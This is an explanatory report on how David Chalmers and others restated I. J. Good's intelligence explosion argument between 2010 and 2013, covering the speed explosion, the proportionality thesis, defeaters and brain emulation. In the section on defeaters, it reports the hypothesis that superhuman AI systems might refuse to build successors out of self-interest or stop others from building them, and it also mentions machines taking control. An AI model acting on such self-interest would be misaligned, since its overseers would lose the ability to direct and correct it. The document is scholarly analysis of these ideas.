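# Academic restatements of the intelligence explosion argument, 2010–2013

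## The argument before it reached academic journals, 1965–2009

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical event in which machines become better than people at designing machines, then design still better ones, until artificial intelligence (AI) is far beyond the human level. The statistician I. J. Good named the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Over the next four decades, the people who discussed it were mostly science fiction writers, futurists and a few computer scientists.

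Scholars took up the intelligence explosion argument between 2010 and 2013. The philosopher David Chalmers analysed it at length in *The Singularity* (2010), published in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, which later printed 26 replies. Eden, Moor and colleagues collected essays for and against the argument in *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012). Part of this work came from the Singularity Institute, a research organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. Two of its members, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, wrote a survey chapter for the 2012 collection, and their colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote a report in 2013 on the returns to intelligence.

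Chalmers defines human-level AI as a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. Muehlhauser and Salamon use a stricter definition, a machine that matches humans in virtually all domains of interest. The two routes to human-level AI are whole brain emulation, a computer model of a brain's structure detailed enough to reproduce its cognitive functions, and de novo AI, in which people invent the software of intelligence without copying a brain. Emulation copies a design that evolution has already produced, so its difficulties lie in scanning and simulation, while de novo AI depends on someone having the right ideas.

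### Good's argument

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

Chalmers fills a small gap in the argument by explaining why a machine that is better than humans at design can also design a machine more intelligent than itself. Suppose people designed the first machine more intelligent than they are. Because it is a better designer than they are, it can design something more intelligent than the best machine they could design. People designed the first machine, so it can design something more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor.

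Good's reasoning gives a rising sequence, which is not enough for an explosion. Gains of a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on never stop, but their total never exceeds one. Good offered no argument that the gains stay large from one generation to the next, and Chalmers's formal version makes that assumption a separate premise.

Good did estimate how much more an ultraintelligent machine would cost than one of human level. B. V. Bowden had remarked on British television in August 1962 that nobody needs a machine with the intelligence of a man, since the usual method of making human brains is easier. Good granted that a machine of ordinary attainments would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could reach ultraintelligence at double the cost. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good 1962) had made a similar argument. It took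 the main problem to be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would then cost many times more, and one with a baby Newton's only a small percentage more than that. People could educate the machine, teach it how it was constructed and ask it to design a larger and more economical successor. Good gave no evidence for either the doubling or the small percentage, but both matter because, if going from average to brilliant adds little to the cost, the human range is narrow and machines will cross it quickly.

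The argument also faced objections from the start. In a note to the 1962 essay, Good considered whether a brain with too many neurons might be impossible to organise, as businesses and countries can be, which would explain why people are not much more intelligent than they are. He preferred more ordinary explanations, such as that the human head is already about as large as it can be without making its owner top-heavy. An editor of the volume added that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would make slow progress on them. Good also considered a machine, taken from a science fiction story, that refuses to design its successor for fear of losing its job. He replied that it could improve itself by acquiring new equipment until nobody would recognise it.

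In his most quoted sentence, Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that man need ever make. Chalmers quotes only that much, leaving out Good's proviso that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge included the proviso when he quoted the passage. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) thought that Good had caught the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences, because such a machine would be no more humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. This is a little unfair to Good, who did write that the human race might become redundant. He valued the machine at a "megakeynes", a million times one estimate of what the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth to the world, but added that he was uncertain whether the value would be positive or negative.

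Both the mechanism and the worry had precedents before 1965. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, finds the mechanism in a 1959 paper by Good, and the expectation that machines would at some stage "take control" in Alan Turing's 1951 work.

### The speed explosion

A second argument, about how fast machines think, often appears alongside Good's. It does not require the quality of their thought to improve. Chalmers traces it to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff and calls it the speed explosion.

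Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, began from the observation that the cost of computing halves about every four years. He took this rate to depend on how many computer scientists are at work. Once machines can do the job of computer scientists, money buys more of them, more of them make computing cheaper, and cheaper computing means that the same money buys still more. He wrote this down as two equations. Let c be the size of the research community, human and artificial, with the human community counting as 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and let R be the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Then

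dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = Ac,

where A is (ln 2)/4, the value that gives a doubling of x every four years so long as c stays at 1. Together they yield

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R.

The infinity comes from the squared term, because a quantity that grows in proportion to its own square becomes infinite at a finite date. A sum earning compound interest grows only in proportion to its size, so it stays finite. Solomonoff put the infinity at 4.62 years with R at 1, meaning that a year's spending at the starting price would buy machines equal to the whole human community. With R at 0.1 it comes after 11.11 years, and with R at 0.01 it comes after 21.51 years, which is less than five times as long as with R at 1 for a hundredth of the spending.

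Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that when one turns up in science, it usually means the equations are breaking down. Computing had kept getting cheaper only because radically new technologies kept arriving, from vacuum tubes to large-scale integrated circuits, and for technologies not yet discovered there was only "a faith based on performance of the past". He thought growth by a factor of at least 100 over those eleven years was very likely, but he expected the period to start late. He guessed that hardware equal to one brain cost ten million dollars in 1985, so ten thousand such machines, his stand-in for the computer science community, would take about forty years to come down to 100 million dollars. The machines would also need software, and he allowed anything from 1 to 50 years for the general theory of problem solving that he saw as the chief bottleneck.

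Solomonoff's equations track the number of researchers and the price of computing. Chalmers notes in passing that Solomonoff also discusses what one might call a population explosion. Yudkowsky's 1996 version, which Chalmers quotes, is purer because the designers get faster but not more numerous. It begins, "Computing speed doubles every two subjective years of work," meaning years as the designers experience them.

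The arithmetic is short. When machines first reach human level they think at human speed, so two subjective years are two ordinary years. At the end of that time their speed doubles. The next two subjective years now take one ordinary year, the two after that take six months, then three months, and so on:

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4.

After n doublings, 4(1 − 1/2ⁿ) years have passed. As n increases, speed grows without limit, while the elapsed time approaches four years without reaching it. In principle, infinitely many doublings therefore fit within four years.

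The tenth doubling takes about a day and a half. The twentieth takes two minutes, in which the designers must finish a new processor, have it made and move onto it. The model speeds up their thinking but doesn't explain why manufacturing or experiments would speed up too. Even if they did, physics would eventually stop the doubling. Chalmers points out that relativity and quantum mechanics, as currently accepted, rule out indefinite doubling, and that finite energy would rule it out even in a classical universe. For example, signals inside a machine can travel no faster than light, so a processor of any given size has a minimum delay. These limits still allow the weaker claim that speed might rise close to them. Chalmers thinks it unlikely that human brains are anywhere near the limits, which would leave plenty of room for faster thinking.

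An intelligence explosion and a speed explosion are logically independent. Each generation of machines could be more intelligent than the last even if each took a decade to design, and machines could think faster and faster without ever having a better idea than their makers would have had, given the time. Chalmers also combines the two: if every two subjective years bring a machine twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, both speed and intelligence pass every finite level within four years. Intelligence grows much more slowly, increasing to about 2.6 times its original level after ten generations, while speed increases about a thousandfold. This assumes that intelligence can be measured on a scale where "10% more" is meaningful.

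### What "singularity" meant, and when it was due

Vinge introduced the word "singularity" in an opinion article in 1983. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had used it in a related way in 1958, when he recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technology's "ever accelerating progress". Vinge's 1993 essay spread it further, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* made it popular in 2005. By then people meant at least three different things by it, which Yudkowsky distinguished in a 2007 taxonomy that Chalmers cites.

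For Kurzweil and his followers, the singularity is accelerating change, in which technology as a whole speeds up along a curve that one can extrapolate. Vinge's "event horizon" is a point beyond which nobody can predict, because minds greater than ours would be making the decisions. The third meaning is Good's intelligence explosion. One of these can easily occur without another. Technology could accelerate for a century without any machine designing a better one, and an intelligence explosion could begin after decades of stagnation. They also require different evidence. Eden and colleagues describe the case for acceleration as an induction from trend curves in computing and economics, whereas Good's argument uses no curve. Chalmers uses "singularity" in Good's sense throughout, whether or not speed also explodes and whether or not anything goes to infinity. The rest of this report uses the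 word in that sense.

Its advocates had been fairly free with dates. Chalmers lists four.

| Author | Year of the forecast | What was to happen | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | By 2000 |
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 |
| Yudkowsky | 1996 | A singularity | By 2021 |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Human-level AI | By 2030 |

The third column matters as much as the fourth because the dates are for different events. Kurzweil's is for a machine at the human level, and Good's is for one far above it. Chalmers also makes Good sound more certain than he was. In the sentence that Vinge quotes, Good called it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. In the 1962 essay, he had guessed 1978 and said that his expectations might be wrong.

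Yudkowsky based his date on extrapolated hardware trends, a method that Chalmers rejects. Yudkowsky had also dropped it by 2010, when his web page was labeled "obsolete". Kurzweil relied on estimates of when whole-brain emulation would become possible. Good's deadline had passed by the time Chalmers was writing, and Yudkowsky's date of 2021 has since passed too. Good's argument does not include a date, so the failed predictions do not refute it, but they are unlikely to have helped its reputation.

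### Why academics stayed away

In 1965 Good found it "curious" that people so seldom made his point outside science fiction, and Chalmers made a similar observation in 2010. Although Good was an eminent academic, his article went largely unappreciated at the time. Later discussion took place on internet forums, in popular books and media, and at workshops that the Singularity Institute ran. Exceptions included writing by Nick Bostrom, Robin Hanson and Hans Moravec, and symposia on superintelligent machines that Douglas Hofstadter organised at Indiana University in 1999 and at Stanford in 2000. Philosophers as a group had not taken up the subject, as Awret (2012) also observed in *Introduction*, which presented the replies to Chalmers.

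Chalmers suggests that the idea's highly speculative flavour "perhaps" put academics off. Awret's list of forerunners fits that guess, since it runs from John Campbell's 1932 science fiction story "The Last Evolution" to Heinlein and Asimov. AI researchers also had a more practical reason to work on other things. Solomonoff complained in 1985 that the commercial success of expert systems, programs built from the knowledge of specialists in one field, had lured bright graduate students away from general theory.

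The best record of what leading AI researchers thought comes from a panel that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) convened in 2008. AAAI's president, Eric Horvitz, commissioned the study and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The *Report from the Panel Chairs* names Margaret Boden, Tom Dietterich, Oren Etzioni and Barbara Grosz among the members. The panel talked by email and telephone for several months and met at Asilomar, California, at the end of February 2009. They chose Asilomar partly because biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the hazards of recombinant DNA. Separate subgroups considered the pace and control of AI, its short-term challenges, and its ethical and legal problems.

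In their interim report that August, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) recorded "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The subgroup that had studied these questions suggested telling the public that such radical outcomes were unlikely and sharing the reasons for scientists' "overall comfort". Some panelists also wanted more technical research to define "intelligence explosion" better, distinguish its possible forms and give a better idea of how likely each one was.

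Those two recommendations fit poorly together, because a panel that thinks a phenomenon still needs defining is not well placed to reassure people about its probability. The interim report also does not give the rationale it proposes to share, and it criticizes no step of Good's reasoning. The closest it comes to a reason is a remark that progress in AI had been "relatively graceful" and that researchers themselves found its pace somewhat disappointing. About five years later, in *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman explained that the warnings had come from outside AI and had struck the panel as too alarmist. He added that a good fraction of researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because machine perception was starting to work. These remarks suggest that the doubts of 2009 were mostly about how far AI had got, and only slightly about whether machines could improve on their own designs.

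Eden and colleagues included the report in their 2012 collection under the heading "Skepticism", as Horvitz and Selman (2012), *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs*, followed by two short comments. In the first, Vinge agrees with the report on two points: that explicit AI research is only part of a very large human undertaking, and that better software and hardware for collaboration matter. He thinks such tools, along with continued conversation about the issues, are the most important measure for a good outcome. He says that, unlike talk of climate change, talk of the singularity is only partly about avoiding disaster, and that more and more people will join the effort, "mostly for happy reasons". He does not address the panel's doubts, but the AI researcher Itamar Arel does in the other comment. Arel thinks the report reflects disappointment that a breakthrough had not come, and warns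 that one still might in the not so distant future.

Chalmers entered the discussion in the same year as the panel. The ideas had interested him since he was a student, before he first heard the word "singularity" in 1997, but an invitation to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York prompted him to work on them. He gave further talks at West Point, Oxford, Delhi and elsewhere, and his 2010 paper grew out of these talks. He claimed little novelty for its themes, which others had discussed many times. He wanted to set out the argument as premises and a conclusion, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion could see which premise they had to deny and what denying it would commit them to.

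## Chalmers's 2010 argument, premise by premise

Chalmers gives the argument three premises and a conclusion:

1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

"AI" here means AI of at least human level. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is at least as far above that person as that person is above a mouse. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. The conclusion follows logically from the premises.

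A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. A nuclear war or a ban on the research could be one. If the term covered everything that might prevent a singularity, the argument would reach only the nearly trivial conclusion that superintelligence will come unless something stops it. Chalmers avoids this by counting only things that stop systems from using a capacity they already have. If nobody ever finds the right ideas for AI, that is not a defeater, because people then lack the capacity and the first premise is false. He admits that the distinction is sometimes unclear. A shortage of resources, for example, could count as an unfavourable circumstance or as a lack of capacity.

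The definition also means that, at each stage, Chalmers only has to show that people or machines will be able to build the next system. He assumes that anyone who has the capacity to do something, is sufficiently motivated and is in reasonably favourable circumstances will do it.

He also assumes at the start that intelligence exists and can be measured and compared between systems, and that extra speed alone does not count as extra intelligence. He later tries to do without the first assumption.

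### Premise 1: there will be AI

Chalmers has two arguments for the first premise. The emulation argument goes as follows:

- The human brain is a machine.
- Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
- If they emulate it, there will be AI.
- So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers uses "emulate" to mean simulating a brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. He supports the first line by arguing that every other organ seems to be a system of parts that interact according to laws, and he sees no reason to think the brain is an exception. For the second line, he argues that a computer can simulate microphysical processes as closely as one likes, so it can simulate any machine made of them. This shows that emulation is possible in principle, but the claim that we will be able to do it "before long"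 needs separate evidence about scanners, computers and neuroscience.

The third premise is nearly true by definition, because Chalmers defines intelligence, for this argument, by behaviour alone. This lets him set aside the objection from the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block that an emulation might behave exactly as a person does and still have no mind. Chalmers thinks they are wrong, but his argument does not depend on it. A machine whose output looks superintelligent would transform the world whether or not it understood anything.

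Other critics denied that a computer could reproduce human thought. J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem that people are more sophisticated than any machine, while Roger Penrose and Hubert Dreyfus argued that no computational machine could emulate human cognition. Chalmers replies that the argument does not require AI to be a computer in the ordinary sense. Penrose thinks the brain exploits quantum processes that no algorithm captures, but he allows that these processes are mechanical. If they are, engineers could in principle build something that exploits them too. The remaining objection is that something nonphysical helps to drive behaviour. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness but sees little evidence for this stronger form, though he does not consider the matter entirely settled.

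His evolutionary argument is shorter:

- Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
- If evolution produced it, then people can produce AI before long.
- So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

People have foresight, which evolution lacked, so they should be able to produce human-level intelligence much faster. The weak point is the second line, because evolution may have needed an enormously complex history that nobody can reproduce, or an enormous amount of luck. Chalmers suggests adding "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both lines, which makes the second more plausible but only moves the worry about luck to the first. After two replies to his paper raised doubts about luck and complexity, he gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role and relied mainly on emulation to support the premise.

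Neither argument is a prediction about which method will succeed first. Besides emulation and artificial evolution, Chalmers lists machine learning and direct programming, though he doubts the latter will succeed. He concedes that every route had proved surprisingly hard, and that the failure of so many reasonable-looking predictions should change people's beliefs significantly.

### Premise 2: from AI to AI+

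The second premise depends on how people make the first AI. An extendible method is one that they can easily improve so that it yields more intelligent systems. Chalmers argues:

- If there is AI, an extendible method will have produced it.
- If an extendible method produced it, people will soon have the capacity to extend that method.
- Extending the method will yield AI+.
- So, absent defeaters, AI+ will follow soon after AI.

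Chalmers says that the second and third lines follow from the definition of "extendible", which leaves only the first to defend. The second does follow, since people can presumably soon improve a method that they can easily improve. The third is less secure, because AI only has to match an average human, while AI+ has to exceed the most intelligent one. An improved method yields a more intelligent system by definition, but the definition doesn't guarantee that the improvement is large enough to cover that distance. A method that people could improve only once, and only slightly, would fit the definition but might still fall short of AI+. If Good was right in guessing that a baby Newton would cost only slightly more to build than an ordinary baby, a small improvement would be enough. Chalmers later wrote that "small finite extendibility is enough" here, which also assumes that the range of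 human intelligence is narrow.

Some ways of producing intelligence are clearly not extendible. The standard example is biological reproduction since, as Chalmers observes, having better sex does not produce more intelligent children. Emulation has a similar problem. A better emulation is one that matches the original brain more closely, so once it is accurate, further accuracy does not make it more intelligent. Reaching AI+ would take some other kind of change.

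This is awkward because emulation is also his main support for the first premise, and that support doesn't establish that there will be an extendible method. Chalmers therefore widens the claim: either an extendible method will produce AI directly, or a nonextendible method will soon lead people to an extendible one. He thinks both are plausible. Emulated researchers on fast hardware, or in large clusters, might find a route to AI+ much sooner than people could. Engineers might also modify the emulations or learn from them how cognition works. They could experiment on an emulation far more freely than on a living brain, but if they had made it by copying, they might not know at first which changes would help. The step from emulation to AI+ therefore rests on a prediction about research and doesn't follow from a definition.

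For the other methods, Chalmers argues that people have been able to improve almost every program ever written, so they could probably improve one that they had programmed to human level. If machine learning had produced the AI, they could improve the learning algorithm and extend the learning process, and they could do much the same with artificial evolution.

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) criticizes Chalmers's sentence about machine learning in what he calls "an otherwise careful analysis". He thinks it confuses being good at a task with being able to improve at learning it. He argues that progress in learning algorithms had been neither especially fast nor easy, and that algorithms often reach a level on a task that no amount of tuning improves. The recent gains in speech and image recognition had come largely from more data and bigger networks,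 and deep learning algorithms had not improved themselves.

Some of this misses the second premise, which only requires that people can improve the method, with or without the machine's help. Using more data and bigger networks is also arguably a way of extending the learning process, which Chalmers had mentioned alongside better algorithms. The remark about self-improvement is now out of date, since Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, lists minor cases in which AI has done part of the work of AI research, such as finding better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks. Walsh's doubt about "soon after" is harder to answer. People have always managed to improve their programs, but that doesn't show they will quickly improve one that already does everything an average person can.

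Chalmers considers two other objections. Humans might be at a limit of possible intelligence, or at least at a local maximum, with no easy path to higher intelligence. Or people might be able to create intelligence up to exactly their own level and no further. He finds neither very plausible in advance, since each would require a limit to fall just where humans happen to be. AI+ could also arise without AI coming first, if people enhanced their own brains. Chalmers counts a brain with computer implants as artificial, so a sufficiently intelligent one would be AI+. He expects enhancement to be at best a first stage, because a biological core is likely to limit speed and perhaps thought.

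### Premise 3: from AI+ to AI++

The third premise contains Good's reasoning, now in the form of a mathematical induction. Call the first AI+ AI₁, and call its creator, whether a human or a machine, AI₀. Let δ be the difference in intelligence between them, and count one system as "significantly" more intelligent than another if it is ahead by at least δ. Each later system, AIₙ₊₁, is one that AIₙ creates and that is significantly more intelligent than AIₙ. Chalmers then argues:

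- If there is AI+, there is an AI₁.
- For every n above 0, if there is an AIₙ, then absent defeaters there will be an AIₙ₊₁.
- If there is an AIₙ for every n, there will be AI++.
- So, if there is AI+, then absent defeaters there will be AI++.

The first line is true by definition. The third follows by arithmetic because Chalmers treats δ as a ratio and AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times. Multiplying repeatedly by the same ratio above 1 eventually exceeds any multiple.

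Chalmers derives the second line from the single substantive claim that a system significantly more intelligent than its creator can create something significantly more intelligent than anything its creator could. Suppose this is true of AI₁. AI₀ created AI₁, so AI₁ can create a system, AI₂, that is ahead of AI₁ by at least δ. AI₂ is ahead of AI₁ by at least as much as AI₁ was ahead of AI₀, so the same reasoning applies to AI₂ and to each later system. Chalmers requires a lead of at least δ at every step, which rules out the dwindling gains that Good's version allowed.

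Chalmers's argument assumes that a rise in intelligence, or at least a rise of the right kind, always brings a proportionate rise in the ability to design intelligent machines. He calls this the proportionality thesis, describes it as the argument's most crucial assumption, and suggests that denying it may be the most promising way to oppose the argument.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on it. Let the starting intelligence be 1 and suppose that every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last. After n generations the level is 1.1ⁿ, which reaches 100 when

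n = ln 100 / ln 1.1 ≈ 48.3,

so the 49th generation is the first to pass a hundredfold increase. Now suppose that the first gain is 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, with each gain half the one before. The level approaches

1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21.

Every machine in this sequence is still more intelligent than its designer, yet no number of generations takes the level past about 1.21. Chalmers mentions the halving pattern himself, and Walsh uses a similar one. Gains can shrink much more gently than this and still prevent an explosion:

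| Gain in each generation | What happens to intelligence |
|---|---|
| 10% every time | Passes 100 times the start at generation 49 and keeps rising |
| 10%, 9.5%, 9.03%, … (each gain 95% of the last) | Levels off at about 7 times the start |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, … (each gain half the last) | Levels off at about 1.21 times the start |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, … (10% divided by the number of the generation) | Never levels off, but takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ generations to reach 100 times the start |

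If the first gain is 10% and each later gain is 95% as large as the one before, the process levels off at about seven times the starting level. If each gain is instead 10% divided by the generation number, growth has no ceiling, but reaching 100 times the starting level takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ generations, which is too slow to count as an explosion.

Chalmers's argument needs only a limited version of the thesis. It can be restricted to machines of one type, as long as people can build an AI+ of that type and each machine of the type can build another. It can also be restricted to one value of δ and a limited number of generations, and he gives 100 as an example. To reach a hundredfold increase within 100 generations, each gain has to be at least about 4.7%. This is much weaker than "always", but it still requires a hundred gains in a row without much decline.

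The thesis also depends on the choice of scale. Replacing a measure of intelligence with its logarithm keeps all the systems in the same order, but it turns a steady 10% gain into a fixed increase, which is a shrinking proportion of the total. So if the thesis is true on one scale, it is almost certainly false on another. Walsh makes the same objection to any claim that intelligence will grow exponentially. Chalmers responds by admitting only measures that agree well enough with intuitive judgements of intelligence. That is reasonable, but intuition doesn't supply a precise unit. People who are confident that Einstein was cleverer than they are would be less confident that he was 40% cleverer.

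Chalmers offers very little evidence for the thesis. He expects gains of 10% in abilities related to intelligence to lead to all sorts of breakthroughs, and so to gains above 10% in the next generation. His one example is Alan Turing. He suggests that the difference in design capacity between Turing and an average human was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer, while an average human would have designed nothing of importance.

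The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, finds two faults in the example. First, it samples growth only at the very beginning of computing, when easy discoveries remained. Sceptics can accept that returns were high then and still expect them to fall later. Second, it conflates intelligence with design capacity. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer, in which case the two do not rise together as the thesis requires. It is also not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, so the example covers only one step.

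These objections seem right, and they leave the thesis without much support in the 2010 paper, although they don't show that it is false. Researchers have since looked for better evidence. For example, *Rebooting the Singularity*, by Tom Davidson of Forethought Research and a co-author, answers recent sceptics with data on progress in machine learning.

The induction also leaves out time. Forty-nine generations take 49 years if each lasts one year, but 490 if each lasts ten, which is too long for "within decades". To justify "soon after", Chalmers adds a premise that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than the human brain, so later steps should take less time than the step from humans to AI+. As with the speed explosion, faster thinking does not guarantee faster building and testing. Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the "generation time" and thinks it has been neglected.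 He shows that growth cannot become infinite at a finite date unless the generation time approaches zero, however quickly the improvements grow. Chalmers's conclusion does not require infinite growth, but it does require several dozen generations to fit into a few decades.

In principle, the process could also begin below the human level. A system of modest intelligence that could repeatedly make significant improvements to itself would pass through AI and AI+ on its way to AI++. Chalmers cites the "Gödel machines" of the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber as a theoretical example, which nobody had implemented. But he thinks humans are the clearest case of a system able to start such a process.

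### The argument without "intelligence"

Many researchers doubt that there is any single property called intelligence, or that a notion devised for comparing people applies to machines. Chalmers answers them by restating the argument in terms of two cognitive capacities, G and H. G is self-amplifying, meaning that increases in G bring at least proportionate increases in the ability to create systems with G. H is a capacity that people care about and that rises with G. If people can create systems with more G than they have, then, absent defeaters, G will explode and H will rise with it. In the original argument, intelligence served as both G and H. Programming ability could serve as G instead, with a particular kind of reasoning as H.

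The formal version defines a second quantity, G′. For any system x, G′(x) is the highest level of G in any system that x has the capacity to create. G is self-amplifying, starting from x, if it meets two conditions:

- G′(x) > G(x), so x can create something with more G than it has itself.
- Among x and the line of systems that descends from it, whenever G(a) > G(b), G′(a)/G′(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b).

Let AI₀ now stand for present-day people. By the first condition, they can create a system AI₁ with more G than they have. Let δ be the ratio G(AI₁)/G(AI₀). By the second condition,

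G′(AI₁) ≥ δG′(AI₀).

Since people created AI₁, G′(AI₀) is at least G(AI₁). It follows that AI₁ can create an AI₂ for which

G(AI₂) ≥ δG(AI₁).

Repeating the step gives G(AIₙ) ≥ δⁿG(AI₀), which grows without limit because δ is greater than 1. A hundredfold increase takes log 100/log δ generations, rounded up, which is 49 when δ is 1.1.

Chalmers requires a much weaker link between G and H. H only has to track G "loosely", which means that for any level of H, some level of G is high enough to guarantee it. If a hundredfold increase in H takes a thousandfold increase in G, for instance, 73 generations of 10% gains in G are enough. But the condition also allows far slower growth. If H were the base-10 logarithm of G, it would still pass every level eventually, but raising it from 1 to 100 would take nearly 2,400 generations, which is too slow to count as "soon after".

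This version has an advantage because programming ability is much easier to test than intelligence in general. Ord notes that recent models of self-improvement often avoid the measurement problem in a similar way, by tracking the computational efficiency of AI. He says these models describe an efficiency explosion, and that an actual model of an intelligence explosion is still missing. This version also keeps the proportionality thesis, now as the second condition in the definition of "self-amplifying", so it needs evidence that some capacity meets that definition.

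Chalmers also argues that an explosion in one ability need not produce an explosion in others. Someone might care about science, philosophy, weapons, world peace or happiness, and Chalmers thinks it is a substantive question whether each related capacity H rises with a self-amplifying capacity G. He finds this more plausible for science than for happiness. The argument can cover more capacities because G need not correlate with H directly, as long as it correlates with the capacity to create systems that have H. A brilliant designer may be no happier than others but might be better at designing happy systems, if it chose to.

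### What might prevent an explosion

Chalmers sorts the obstacles by what an explosion requires: a capacity that amplifies itself, a correlation between that capacity and others that matter, and systems that use the self-amplifying capacity.

Structural obstacles could prevent self-amplification. Human intelligence might already be close to the highest possible level, but Chalmers thinks that physics gives little reason to believe this and that it would be surprising if evolution had only just reached the limit. Higher levels might also exist while people remain unable to create anything above their own. He relies on his arguments for the first two premises to answer this objection. Finally, improvement by small steps might get stuck at a local maximum. He replies that the space of possible minds has so many dimensions that some path upward is likely, and that designers can leap to a promising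 region they have seen from a distance. This reply makes it less likely that progress would stop altogether, but it does not show how large the steps would be.

Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. Besides pointing to Turing and the hoped-for breakthroughs, he answers that a limited increase in intelligence combined with a large increase in speed would have at least some of the effects of an intelligence explosion. That may well be true, but it is a fallback, because he had stipulated that speed does not count as intelligence. A fast machine slightly cleverer than Einstein would therefore not be AI++.

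Correlation obstacles arise if the capacity that explodes turns out to be useless for anything else. Machines might keep getting better at programming without improving at science or at making peace. Chalmers regards this as an open question. He suspects that enough capacities will correlate to make an explosion interesting, but gives little argument for this.

Chalmers considers manifestation obstacles, or defeaters, the most serious of the three classes. Some are situational, such as a global war or an accident with self-replicating nanotechnology, either of which could end technological progress. He says he cannot exclude either. Most feedback loops in nature also run out of energy or some other resource. He expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+, which could then find more.

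Chalmers thinks the other defeaters, which are motivational, are the most likely. People might stop wanting to build AI or AI+ as the prospect came closer, or governments might use laws, money or armies to prevent it. AI+ systems might not want successors, either because people had designed them that way or because they were intelligent enough to see that a successor would not be in their interests. They might also be able to stop anyone else from building one. Chalmers takes the idea of a machine that refuses to build its successor more seriously than Good did.

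He gives no separate argument for the ranking, but his discussion suggests why he chose it. He has at least a partial reply to each structural obstacle and to the shortage of resources. His only reply about motives is one he attributes to supporters of the singularity, that a single AI+ with a strong desire to create greater AI+ would be enough. He accepts that this may be correct if such a machine comes first. If it comes later, other AI+ systems may already be able to control it. The outcome then depends on what future machines want and can do, which he thinks is very difficult to predict. Motives can also interrupt the process at any of its three stages, even without a disaster.

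None of this counts against the argument, because its conclusion applies only if there are no defeaters. The argument could still be sound if a motivational defeater prevented a singularity, but it would be unsound if the proportionality thesis were false. Chalmers thinks it far from obvious that there will be any defeaters. When he discussed the subject with cadets and staff at West Point, someone asked whether the US government might try to prevent AI or AI+ because of the risks. The consensus was that it would not, because doing so would only make it more likely that a foreign power developed them first.

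## Brain emulation as evidence, 2008–2012

Chalmers gave two arguments for his first premise, and the one from emulation became its main support. It appealed because people could copy a brain without first having a theory of intelligence, and because the job looked like engineering. Someone could list the instruments needed, work out how far existing ones fell short, and estimate when better ones would arrive.

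Much of the evidence came from a single technical report, *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), in which Sandberg and Bostrom drew up a roadmap from the microscopes and computers of their day to a working copy of a human brain. The report grew out of a two-day workshop that the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford held in May 2007 for specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology. Sandberg and Bostrom contrasted emulation, which seemed to have a well-defined goal, with AI, where nobody had a clear measure of how far there was left to go. They warned that much of the roadmap was speculative and called it a first draft.

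### Copying a brain without understanding it

In the roadmap's terms, a simulation reproduces what a system does, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of that behavior, down to a chosen level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that is not in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation of the diarist's brain would either find the memory or report that it was missing.

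To build an emulation, people need a database of the brain's parts and connections, and the rules for how each part changes from moment to moment. They don't need to know what the parts are for. Suppose the brain combines concepts by making groups of neurons fire in rhythm. Accurate models of the neurons, correctly connected, would fire in the same rhythm even if the programmers didn't know it had a purpose. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that researchers need some understanding of function to decide which data to collect and to test the result, but they think this is far less than a full theory of the mind.

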